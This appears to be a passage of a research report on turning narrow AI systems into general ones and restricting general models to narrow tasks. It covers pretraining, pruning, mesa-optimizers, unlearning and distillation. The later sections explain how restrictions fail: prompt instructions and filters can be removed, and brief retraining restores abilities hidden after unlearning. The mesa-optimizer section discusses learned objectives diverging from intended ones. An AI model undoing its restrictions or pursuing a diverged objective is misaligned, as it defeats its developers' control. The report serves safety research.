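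In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or deleting its duplicates. After 2.1 million tokens of this data, a small model needed 45 per cent less web text to reach its usual performance. The saving was 33 per cent for computer code and 14 per cent for mathematics. In separate tests on small algorithmic tasks, most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer. The first phase had therefore taught the network something specific, not merely adjusted its weights to a convenient size.

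The largest early result used cellular automata, grids of cells that change state according to the states of their neighbours. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a new random rule to generate each sequence, so the model had to work out the rule from the sequence itself. After 164 million tokens of this, a model with 3 billion parameters learned from educational web pages 1.6 times as fast as one without this training, so it needed about 38 per cent less training on those pages to reach the same level. A model about half the size learned 1.3 times as fast and needed 23 per cent less.

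These results indicate that training without any language can help a network learn language, but they conflict on which weights are worth keeping. Lee and colleagues found that the attention layers provided most of the benefit, and that keeping the other main layers, which process each token separately, made learning from web text worse. Jiang and colleagues found almost the reverse for web text, where keeping only those other layers raised their saving from 45 to 58 per cent. Someone converting a narrow system would probably have to test which parts to keep.

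### Whether the saving lasts

All of these models are small by current standards, and a head start can fade as training goes on. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues trained larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of text. They scored each model on ten tests of reading, science, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. A model with 3 billion parameters that was trained first on brackets averaged 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the same model without that first phase averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. Training on brackets first therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens, or 25 per cent.

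The benefit was less dependable elsewhere. It averaged 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.3 at 3 billion, though the larger model also had less text per parameter. The model with 3 billion parameters gained nothing with one of the four text mixtures tested. Training on deleting duplicates, which had helped Jiang's smaller models, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues think the useful tasks teach a network to look far back in a sequence for a particular item, whereas deleting duplicates only requires a running record of what has appeared. Researchers choose artificial tasks in the hope that they will help with language, but the maker of a protein predictor has to train it on proteins, and that task could either help or hurt.

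Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) pose the most serious challenge to these savings in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They repeated one of the cellular automaton experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and again found a benefit, a 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity. They then found that changing the scale of the random numbers that fill the network's input layer before training improved the ordinary model by 9.0 per cent, and the advantage of the automata vanished. At least in that experiment, the first phase had been making up for poorly scaled initial numbers.

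Stern and colleagues also gave each method its best starting weights and varied the amount of text. Artificial data made from brackets and automata still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage had gone by a billion. In a stricter test, the artificial data and the text shared a fixed amount of computation. Including artificial data never reduced the error on text more than using all the computation on text did, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. This test is too strict for someone converting an existing narrow system, because the narrow training is already complete. The first test is fairer because it allowed extra computation for the artificial data, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens, a 300th of the text GPT-3 used.

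The two 2026 results don't directly contradict each other. Stern and colleagues tested only models below a billion parameters and mainly measured how well they predicted text. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested larger models and measured test scores, but used only one way of setting the initial weights. Until someone varies the initial weights at the larger sizes, artificial data chosen to help could plausibly give either no saving or a saving of a quarter.

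Stern and colleagues also found that networks quickly forgot what they had learned in the first phase. Error on brackets, automata or code began to rise as soon as training switched to ordinary text. Someone converting a genome model may not mind if it gets worse at DNA, but training that overwrites the old skills may also overwrite whatever in them was useful for English. Mixing a little of the old data into every batch prevented the forgetting but did not reliably improve performance on text. The attention heads that Hu and colleagues traced suggest that a network can still keep some of the mechanisms behind its old skills.

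### What remains after saving a third

Suppose a narrow start saves a third of the training text, even at full scale. To match DeepSeek V3, the general model compared with Evo 2 above, the developer would still need about 9.9 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, and 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.28 × 10²⁴. The reduced figure is nearly the same amount of computation as Evo 2's entire training. A run that would have taken 90 days would take 60 on the same chips, and the later fine-tuning would be no shorter.

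Doing two-thirds of the work is not a small change by the definition used here. To qualify, starting from a narrow system would have to cut the work by 90 per cent, and none of these experiments comes close to that.

The example also assumes that the saving is a fixed share of the training text, but it might be a fixed number of tokens. If a narrow start saved 21 billion tokens however long the training, it would cut DeepSeek V3's training text by about 0.14 per cent. The evidence is mixed. In Lee's largest run the speed-up grew as training went on, and in Yamaguchi's the gain in test scores held roughly steady up to 100 billion tokens, but in Stern's experiments the benefit shrank to nothing. General models now train on more than a hundred times as much text as the longest of these runs used.

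### In-context learning in a genome model

Artificial sequences are only a stand-in for a real narrow system, but there is some direct evidence about what Evo 2 learned from DNA that might be useful elsewhere. *In-context learning* is the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the input without changing the weights, as GPT-3 had already shown. Researchers have often attributed it to special features of human language, such as the way sentences repeat a pattern with different words.

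Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested that explanation by giving the same puzzles to Evo 2 and to Qwen3, a family of language models. Each puzzle used one of 100 hidden rules for turning one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing it or flipping every bit. The model saw several examples of the rule and had to apply it to a new string. The researchers wrote the zeros and ones as two randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo 2 and as two random digits for Qwen3, so neither model could rely on having seen the puzzles before.

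For both models, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled. With a single example, Evo 2 did far worse than it would have by always guessing the most common answer. It improved faster than Qwen3 as the number of examples grew, and did best at copying and local changes. Qwen3 was better at rules that depended on one particular bit or on a summary of the whole string. Some earlier genome models had also learned from examples, but only after developers trained them specifically to do so.

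This is the best evidence that a narrow system's weights can contain something of general use. Lee and colleagues found a possible mechanism in their own models. Some attention heads look back to what followed an earlier copy of the current token, which works on any kind of sequence. After training on automata, the models had 22 times as many of these heads as randomly initialised models had.

But Breslow and colleagues didn't train Evo 2 on text, so their results don't show how much training would be saved. A language model acquires in-context learning during ordinary pretraining, so starting with it would save a lot only if acquiring it took up a large part of that training. Evo 2 would still have to learn English vocabulary, facts about the world and how to write a program, none of which is required for rules about eight-bit strings.

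### Why moving from broad to narrow is easier

Optimism about reusing weights comes partly from experiments that ran in the opposite direction. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze all but about 0.1 per cent of GPT-2's weights and trained only the input and output layers and a few other parameters. They then tested it on seven tasks unrelated to language, and it did about as well as Transformers trained entirely on each task. They also froze networks with other starting weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tasks.

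| Starting weights | Arithmetic on lists | Handwritten digits | Photographs | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on language | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 12.7 |
| Trained to remember strings of bits | 35.4 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 7.8 |
| Trained on images | 37.4 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 7.5 |
| Random | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 9.3 |

This success doesn't show that a narrow system will convert easily into a general one. Each target was a single, fairly small task, such as sorting photographs into ten categories. A network trained on language contains many ways to combine information, and a new output layer can pick out the few that help with such a task. But a narrow network's weights lack most of what a general system needs, and a new output layer can't supply it.

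The second row of the table is closer to the case of a narrow system, because remembering strings of bits is a very narrow skill. Compared with random weights, training on this skill gave much better results on handwritten digits, slightly better results on lists and photographs, and worse results on proteins. Even these results only show transfer from one narrow task to another. Random weights also did surprisingly well, so part of the success in the first row came from the Transformer architecture and not from anything the network had learned.

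### When narrow training gets in the way

Continuing from an earlier training run, called *warm-starting*, can produce a worse network than training from random weights. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) describes image classifiers that trained on part of a dataset until they stopped improving, and then on all of it. They were worse at recognising new images than classifiers that had trained on the whole dataset from random weights. The gap was smaller when the first portion of data overlapped more with the full set. This is discouraging for converting a model from DNA to English, because the two kinds of data have almost no overlap.

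The researchers closed the gap by shrinking all the weights towards zero and adding a little random noise before continuing training. Someone converting a narrow system into a general one could do the same. But the warm-started networks that performed well had kept little from their first round of training, so avoiding the harm may mean giving up much of what the narrow system had learned.

Repeated retraining causes a related problem. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that networks that keep learning new things with standard methods gradually lose the ability to learn, until they do no better than a shallow network, one with very few layers. This happened in both image recognition and reinforcement learning. A conversion might involve only one change of data, so the result applies more to a narrow system that its owner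 has already retrained many times.

Very long training on one kind of data may also make a network less adaptable. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports this for several language models and gives a theoretical argument that the damage is worst when the new task is poorly matched to the old one. In that case, limiting how far fine-tuning moves the weights may not prevent the damage. Evo 2 trained on about 230 tokens per parameter, while a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation recommends about 20. DNA and English are also very poorly matched. But these findings are about fine-tuning. Training on trillions of tokens of text would give far more opportunity to repair the damage, though it would take nearly as much computation as starting again.

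The experiments that found savings avoided most of these problems by keeping the narrow phase very short. Lee and colleagues used about one token of automata for every 600 tokens of text in their largest run, and Yamaguchi and colleagues used about one token of brackets for every 100. Evo 2, by contrast, was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA, nearly two-thirds the number of text tokens used to train DeepSeek V3. Hu and colleagues got their best result from the shortest bracket training they tried, 500 steps, and performance on text got worse with more. A finished narrow system has had far more narrow training than the networks in these experiments, so their savings may well overstate how useful its weights would be.

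### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have taken a large, finished narrow system and trained it further until it was broadly competent. This would make little sense for Stockfish or AlphaFold 2, whose networks cannot handle text. Evo 2 is a better candidate because its weights are public and it accepts ordinary letters as input.

A first test would train two networks of the same design on text, one starting from Evo 2's weights and the other from well-chosen random weights, and compare them at several points. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training each network on 100 billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1 per cent of the compute used to train Evo 2. That would be enough to show whether the saving was positive or negative, and whether it was growing or shrinking. To test generality, the comparison would also need tasks that neither network had trained for,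 because a network can get better at predicting text well before it can do much with it. Extending the result to trillions of tokens would still be a guess, and another kind of narrow system might give a different result.

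## Whether a strong narrow system can be built without a general one

Starting from a narrow system's weights would probably save a developer little effort in building a general one. That is reassuring only where strong narrow systems really are narrow, and in some fields they may not be. If a network must train on a wide range of tasks before it can do one hard task well, a company that wants an excellent coding assistant has to build or buy a general system and restrict it. The product would still contain the general system, and a little fine-tuning might be enough to remove the restrictions.

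Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that the best models at maths and coding also know about Roman history and home cooking. Most specialised models are general ones with extra training. Developers may build them this way because it is convenient, since one general model can serve many customers, or because nothing else works as well. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to test whether broad training is ever necessary.

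### A task that needs easier tasks first

The task uses *parity*, whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input has control bits, which select a subtask, and task bits, some of which determine the answer. Suppose there are two control bits and six task bits. Subtask A is to find the parity of task bits 1, 3 and 4, and subtask B is to find the parity of bits 2, 5 and 6. If the task bits are 101101, A's bits are 1, 1 and 1 and B's are 0, 0 and 1, so both answers are odd. When both control bits are on, the network has to give the parity of all six bits, which is even because four of them are ones. The network is trained only on inputs and correct answers, so it has to learn which bits matter.

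The combined task is easy for a network that can already do A and B, because it only has to compare their answers. Learning the combined task directly is very hard, because a network that has found only some of the relevant bits, even five of the six, still predicts their parity no better than chance.

For the main experiment, Michaud and colleagues used 64 task bits and four subtasks of four bits each, so the composite task required the parity of 16 bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. They trained 40 small networks, each with different random starting weights, on the four subtasks and the composite together. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within the limit of 2 × 10⁹ samples, typically using no more than a tenth of that. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within the same limit.

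The likely explanation is that the first layer works out the subtasks and the second combines them. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) learned much faster than networks with one, even when both had about the same number of weights. But the subtasks also helped the networks with one hidden layer, so the explanation is incomplete.

Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and doubt that the effect is always this strong in practice. Even their broad training set contained only the four parts of the composite task. A developer who knew the parts of a real task could train on those and still end up with a narrow system. But nobody can list all the skills that go into reading a contract or fixing a large program. Developers can include those skills without knowing what they are by training on nearly everything.

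In some fields, developers can prepare a model for hard problems using easier ones from the same field. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to solve geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. When they trained it directly on very hard problems, it completed few of them and learned poorly. When they used only easy problems, it did much worse on the Olympiad ones. Raising the difficulty in stages worked, and every stage used only geometry. However, their model had started as a general language model, so the result doesn't show that geometry alone would have been enough.

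### Trimming a general network

If a developer does have to start with a general network, they then need to separate the wanted skill from the rest. This would be simple if each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a layer, because the developer could delete the neurons for all the other skills. This kind of deletion is called *pruning*.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, each with three subtasks and their composite, then tried to remove one composite task while keeping the other. They scored each neuron by how much the error on the wanted task changed when they switched it off, and deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first. Performance on the wanted task usually fell quickly, because many neurons contributed to both families. Another 1,000 steps of training often restored it. That is too little training to learn the task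 from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived the pruning.

A little retraining also often brought back some of the unwanted skill, even after the researchers had deleted as many neurons as the wanted task could do without. The result varied widely with the random starting weights, and some networks lost the unwanted skill permanently.

They got a cleaner separation by training on the wanted task with an added penalty:

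error on the wanted task + λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of neuron g), summed over every neuron g

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty applies to each neuron's weights as a group, training tends to shrink all of a neuron's weights to zero, which leaves fewer neurons in use. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill. Retraining no longer recovered the unwanted task, regardless of how many neurons they had deleted.

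They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and retrained what remained on files of Python code. For a given network size and amount of Python data, this gave a lower error than training a new network from random weights. It also beat *distillation*, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, here a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The result was similar in an experiment on recognising only the even handwritten digits, where pruning was the only method that consistently reached 97 per cent accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

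These comparisons leave out the resources used to build Llama, the general model that was pruned. They show that someone who already has a general model should prune it, but they don't show that narrow training could never reach the same standard.

Surprisingly, deleting parts of Llama at random did more harm at first than deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, but after retraining the two did about equally well. In one pair of runs, when the model pruned by importance matched the original model's error of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model's error was 1.301. The skills needed for Python therefore don't seem to sit in a separate set of neurons. Inaccurate importance scores may also partly explain why random deletion did as well. To save computation, the researchers estimated each part's importance instead of measuring it directly. The estimates agreed fairly well with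 direct measurements for neurons (a correlation of 0.80), but hardly at all for the channels that carry information between layers (0.05).

Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python. Deleting half of a network and retraining it on code presumably damages its knowledge of history, but nobody measured how badly, or how quickly the knowledge would return. In the toy networks, a skill can be removed so thoroughly that brief retraining won't restore it. Michaud and colleagues also say that a more sophisticated way of choosing what to delete might separate skills better.

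### How varied tasks can favour a general procedure

The opposite worry is that narrow training might produce a more general system than the developer intended. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a network that has stored many rules of thumb from one that searches, meaning that it scores possible actions or plans against an internal objective and picks the best. They call the second kind a *mesa-optimizer*, and are concerned that training might give it an objective different from the one the developers intended.

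They expect search to become more likely as tasks become more varied, and give a simple model of why. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. The optimisation available for each situation is:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimisation, in bits, that training supplies, and N is the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network's own search adds x bits each time it runs, and building that search uses f(x) bits of training. The remaining P − f(x) bits are divided among all N situations, while the search adds its full x bits in each one.

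Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search uses up 20 bits of training. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 100 bits for each. A network with 20 bits of search gets (1,000 − 400)/10 + 20 = 80, so search makes it worse. With 100 situations, the network without search gets only 10 bits for each, while the one with search gets 6 + 20 = 26. At this rate, search helps once there are more than 20 situations. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could make a mesa-optimizer less likely by keeping each system's training tasks highly restricted.

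They describe this as a toy model with many questionable simplifications. One is the assumption that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. In most real fields, situations overlap, so rules of thumb apply to more situations than the formula implies, and a developer could include more variety before search became worthwhile.

Another of their arguments weakens the case for restriction. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general procedure can be simpler than a long list of specific answers. Their example is a network trained to solve a single maze. If the route passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each, a list of the correct turns takes about 10,000 bits, while a program that can solve any maze might take only a few thousand. A training method that selected the shortest working program would produce the general solver, even though it was trained on only one maze.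 For a maze with 50 junctions, it would produce the list, because the list would be shorter.

Restricting a system to one task is therefore not enough if that task is long and complicated. Hubinger and colleagues add that penalising long programs during training makes search more likely, while penalising slow ones makes it less likely, because search takes time each time the network runs.

### What networks learn from one maze or many

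Actual training methods do not search for the shortest program, and models trained on only a few examples mostly memorise them. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a game called Zelda came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on others. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they played new levels as well as familiar ones.

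Mazes were especially hard. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used random mazes up to 25 squares across, and after training on 20,000 of them, agents were still much better at those mazes than at new ones. This test differs somewhat from the case Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because the agents saw only the 9-by-9 patch around them and so had to explore and remember, and because small mazes have short routes. The prediction about one enormous maze is still untested, but training clearly doesn't produce a general solver by default.

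*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the effect of the number of tasks by varying how many different ones a Transformer saw in training. Each task had a hidden rule that multiplied eight input numbers by eight fixed coefficients and added the results, with some random noise. The Transformer saw up to 16 examples that followed the same rule and had to predict each answer from the examples before it.

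When trained on up to about 64 rules, the network behaved as if every new problem had to follow one of them. It did very well on those rules and badly on new ones. With more training rules it began to do better on new ones, and its behaviour changed qualitatively somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below that threshold, more examples of the same rules pushed the network towards memorising them, while above it, more examples pushed it towards ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule of this form and that nobody had programmed into the network.

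*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that the same shift is very robust across different settings, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that it persists when the training tasks resemble one another in a structured way. The cause is less certain. The compression argument fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that a stronger pressure towards small weights lowered the threshold. They also found that larger networks had a higher threshold, presumably because they had more room to memorise. But Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found that largely independent parts of a small Transformer did the memorising and the generalising. On their account, the shift depends on how fast each part learns, and the network can generalise without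 first running out of memory.

These experiments support task restriction in principle, because a network with few enough tasks did not learn the general method. But a threshold of tens of thousands of tasks is low compared with the variety in most real datasets, even those on a single subject. Evo 2 trained only on DNA, yet it learned to infer unfamiliar rules from examples. DNA may contain a great many different tasks for a network to learn, even though a person choosing data would consider it a narrow subject.

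A general procedure learned in one field can still be useless outside it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network with only 1.29 million parameters that had trained on 900,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. From the network's internal state, they could predict the direction of box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Editing that state changed what the network did, so it was using a plan. They found no sign that it compared rival plans by their value, as a mesa-optimizer would, though they have low confidence in that conclusion.

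*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network plans. The network extends a path forwards from each box and backwards from each target, one square at a time, and erases stretches that run into walls. It had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but when the researchers made the weights that extend the paths 1.4 times as strong, it solved a level of 40 by 40. Those same weights encode how a box moves when pushed up, down, left or right, so the network could not plan anything other than Sokoban without new weights. It is therefore narrow by the definition used here, even though it plans.

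### Leading specialist systems in 2025 and 2026

Toy networks can show that something is possible, but to find out which fields need a general model, we have to look at what developers have managed to build. The table sorts some of the leading systems by the starting point of their training.

| Field | Trained on the field's own data | Started from a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 3, ESMFold2 | None known among the leaders |
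| Weather | AIFS, GraphCast, Aurora | None known among the leaders |
| Driving | The part of Waymo's system that handles sensor data | The part of Waymo's system that interprets unusual scenes |
| Mathematics | Some of the networks in AlphaGeometry 2 | InternGeometry and the general models that reached gold-medal standard in 2025 |
| Coding | None known among the leaders | OpenAI's Codex models, Qwen2.5-Coder |

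Protein prediction is the clearest success for narrow training. The research organisation Biohub released ESMFold2 in May 2026 and claims that it leads standard tests of predicting how proteins bind to each other and to antibodies (Biohub, 2026). ESMFold2 relies on ESMC, a model trained like a language model, but on about 2.8 billion protein sequences instead of text. ESMC is broad within biology but does not use English.

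The strongest system may be one that outsiders cannot classify as narrow or general. Isomorphic Labs announced a drug-design system called IsoDDE in February 2026 and claimed more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of predicting how proteins bind to small molecules. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, reports that it is also ahead on antibodies, with about 76 per cent accuracy against 48. The company has kept the system proprietary, so scientists who build open alternatives can only guess how to reproduce its results. Several open alternatives, including Boltz-2 and Chai-1, now roughly match AlphaFold 3.

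Weather forecasting is similar. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its AIFS model alongside its conventional forecasts since February 2025. AIFS and DeepMind's GraphCast both learned from decades of reconstructed past weather. Microsoft first trained Aurora on a wide mixture of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it for air pollution, ocean waves and other tasks. Language models are also trained broadly and then fine-tuned for narrower tasks, but all of Aurora's training was within one field.

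Driving no longer looks like a clear example of a strong narrow system built without a general one. Michaud and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a system that doesn't need training on a broad collection of text, and a car can learn a lot from driving data alone. But Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, said in December 2025 that one part of its system builds on Google's general model Gemini. That part uses Gemini's knowledge of the world to interpret rare and complicated scenes, while another part works directly on the sensor data. General knowledge seems to help most with situations too unusual to appear often in driving data.

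Mathematics allows the best comparison, because developers have tried both approaches on the same 50 Olympiad geometry problems. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 combines language models that suggest extra points to draw with a hand-written program that deduces what follows. The language models trained on about 300 million artificial theorems. The full system solved 42 of the problems, though the deduction program could solve 16 by itself. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) compares two of the system's networks, each with about 3 billion parameters. One trained only on geometry, and the other trained first on a range of public mathematics data. The second started with a lower error, but after 200 billion tokens of geometry their errors were level, and they solved about the same number of problems.

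InternGeometry, the system from Zhao and colleagues, solved 44 of the 50 problems. It began as a general language model with 32 billion parameters and used only 13,000 geometry examples, about 0.004 per cent of the number used for AlphaGeometry 2. Those examples don't include the enormous amount of text and mathematics the model had already learned from. The two systems' results suggest that a developer who can generate hundreds of millions of examples doesn't need a general model for Olympiad geometry, but that starting from one removes the need for nearly all of those examples.

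General models have also improved quickly without any such specialisation. In DeepMind's comparison from early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of the 50 problems. By July 2025, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, including the geometry problem, and had written their proofs in ordinary language.

In coding, the leading systems are general models with further training on software. Qwen2.5-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was also made this way, although Michaud and colleagues cite it as an exception. Alibaba continued pretraining its general Qwen2.5 models on a mixture of about 70 per cent code, 20 per cent ordinary text and 10 per cent mathematics. It also tried mixtures with more code, which produced models that were worse at programming. This is probably the best evidence from a real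 product that breadth improves a narrow skill. It makes sense that breadth helps, because people describe the program they want in ordinary language, and the program usually has to deal with something outside computing, such as invoices or train times.

More breadth doesn't always help. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robot model trained on 12 tasks did better on those 12 than a model trained on all 100. Choosing among a set of such specialists raised the success rate across the 100 tasks from 27.2 to 40.6 per cent, although part of the gain came from picking the best saved version and settings for each task. *CODA* (2025) reports the reverse for computer use. A model trained on recordings of four specialist models at work, each trained on a different piece of software, did better than those specialists.

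Narrow training has worked best in fields that produce plenty of their own data and where inputs and outputs have a fixed form, as in protein and weather prediction. General models do better where instructions come in ordinary language or rare cases require knowledge from outside the field. But this pattern reflects what developers chose to build, and anyone who can already get a general model cheaply has little reason to test whether a narrow one would be good enough. A rule that allowed only narrow training would probably do little harm to protein prediction. In coding, it would either leave users with much weaker tools or push developers towards trimmed-down general systems.

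### Many skills or one procedure

Michaud and colleagues raise the underlying question at the end of their paper. A general model's ability might consist of a very large number of separate skills that happen to share a network, or it might come mainly from a single procedure for working things out, which the model applies to whatever it knows.

If ability consists of separate skills, a developer should be able to move the ones a task needs into a small network without losing anything that matters. Strong narrow systems would then be possible in every field, even if someone had to build a general system first to get the skills. Turning a narrow system into a general one would take a lot of work, because the developer would have to add the missing skills more or less one at a time. If ability instead comes from a single general procedure, any system that is strong enough at a hard task would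 already contain it. A developer could remove facts about history or chemistry from a coding assistant, but removing the procedure would ruin its ability to program. Making the system general would then mostly mean adding knowledge, which might be much faster than training from random weights.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) leans towards the view that skills are separate. It notes that many large models use only some of their parameters for each input, and takes this as a sign that even apparently general systems specialise internally. This is weak evidence, since AlphaGeometry 2's networks are built the same way and do only geometry. The geometry networks' results support the view a little better. The network with broader mathematical training was no stronger overall, but it suggested slightly different constructions, and the combined system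 solved more problems than either kind of network did alone. The two kinds of network therefore look more like overlapping sets of skills than stronger and weaker versions of one procedure.

Other results are harder to assign to one view. The Sokoban network learned a single procedure, but it works only for Sokoban. Evo 2's ability to learn from examples applies to any sequence it can read, which fits the single-procedure view better. Llama's tolerance of random pruning fits either view, since a network could spread many separate skills across all its neurons or keep several copies of one procedure. A network may also combine the two, with a few widely useful mechanisms and a great many specific skills that depend on them.

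Researchers could learn more by testing the pruned Python models on history, medicine and unfamiliar puzzles, before and after a little retraining. If the skills are separate, the models should have lost most of their ability in these subjects and should relearn each one slowly, and relearning one should help little with the others. If there is a single procedure, the models should still do fairly well on puzzles that need no special knowledge and should pick up a new subject about as fast as the original Llama.

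## General systems restricted to narrow tasks

A company that wants a narrow coding assistant will probably start from a general model, as the makers of the leading coding systems did, and then have to restrict it to coding. Restoring the general system is easier than building one from scratch, because the ability is in the weights, or once was. How much easier depends on how deep the restriction goes. The developer can surround the model with instructions and filters, fine-tune it to decline other tasks, try to erase an ability from its weights, train a new network to copy only the permitted behaviour, or leave some material out of pretraining.

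These options can be compared by how much retraining it takes to restore the lost abilities. But nearly all the measurements come from experiments that removed a single topic, such as medicine or hazardous biology, and left general language and reasoning intact. They therefore don't show how much retraining it would take to restore generality.

### Instructions, filters and fine-tuning

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) uses *scoping* to mean restricting a general model to one purpose. An assistant that answers questions about software documentation needs a general command of language, but its owner may not want it to write poetry or discuss physics. Yunis and colleagues tried several methods on three families of language models: instructions in the prompt, fine-tuning, preference learning (training on pairs of answers, one of them marked as better)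 and circuit breaking. *Circuit breaking* keeps a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, roughly as they were for permitted requests and scrambles them for the rest. They conclude that scoping is possible across a broad variety of tasks.

Most research on removing abilities targets one dangerous subject. Scoping is closer to a restricted design as defined here, because the model should refuse everything outside its purpose. But scoping methods mainly change the model's behaviour rather than its abilities. Anyone who controls the software can remove instructions and outside filters, like those on the retailer's bot, without retraining the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that training a model to avoid certain behaviour leaves the underlying abilities in place.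 Researchers have repeatedly found that a little further training can undo such restrictions, sometimes even when the training is unrelated to the blocked subject.

### Unlearning

*Unlearning* is further training that aims to remove an ability instead of just discouraging its use. The developer collects examples of the unwanted ability, called the forget set, and examples of abilities to keep, called the retain set. In one of the simplest methods, gradient difference, training minimises:

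error on the retain set − error on the forget set

The minus sign rewards the network for getting worse at the forget set. A second method, maximising entropy, pushes the network towards giving every possible token equal probability on the forget set. A third method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations for forget-set text in a random direction and keeps the activations for other text near their original values.

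Lee and colleagues tested whether such training could remove an ability even if it changed the model's behaviour perfectly. They trained one network with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual network to copy the second's output probabilities in both languages until the two almost agreed, so it behaved like a network that had never seen Korean. But when they trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They got the same result when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

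Something useful for Korean had therefore remained in the weights without showing in the outputs. Someone who could only query the two networks would have found almost no difference between them, although one was much easier to convert back. This is a more serious problem for restricted designs than the weakness of any particular unlearning method, because a better method of the same kind would still be designed only to produce the right outputs.

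### Distillation into a fresh network

In the same experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a third network to copy the oracle, starting from random weights. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The fast relearning had come from the old weights, so the obvious remedy is to discard them.

A developer doesn't normally have an oracle to copy, so the researchers applied ordinary unlearning to a model and distilled the result into a fresh network. The student learned the abilities that its teacher still displayed, but mostly not the hidden ones. It relearned the forgotten ability much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a network whose training data had never included it. The method depended on a good teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, maximising entropy produced a teacher with 80 per cent accuracy on the retained operations and 1.3 per cent on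 the forgotten ones. RMU produced one with 62 and 6.8 per cent, and its student resisted relearning less well.

Training a fresh network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one instead of replacing it. The student's starting weights are:

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old network to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0.6, each old weight keeps 40 per cent of its value. If α and β are both 1, nothing of the old network remains. The student then learns to imitate the undamaged teacher until it has recovered most of the retained abilities. Nearly the same operation helped warm-started image classifiers learn new data, although losing the results of earlier training, which is the purpose here, was a drawback in that work.

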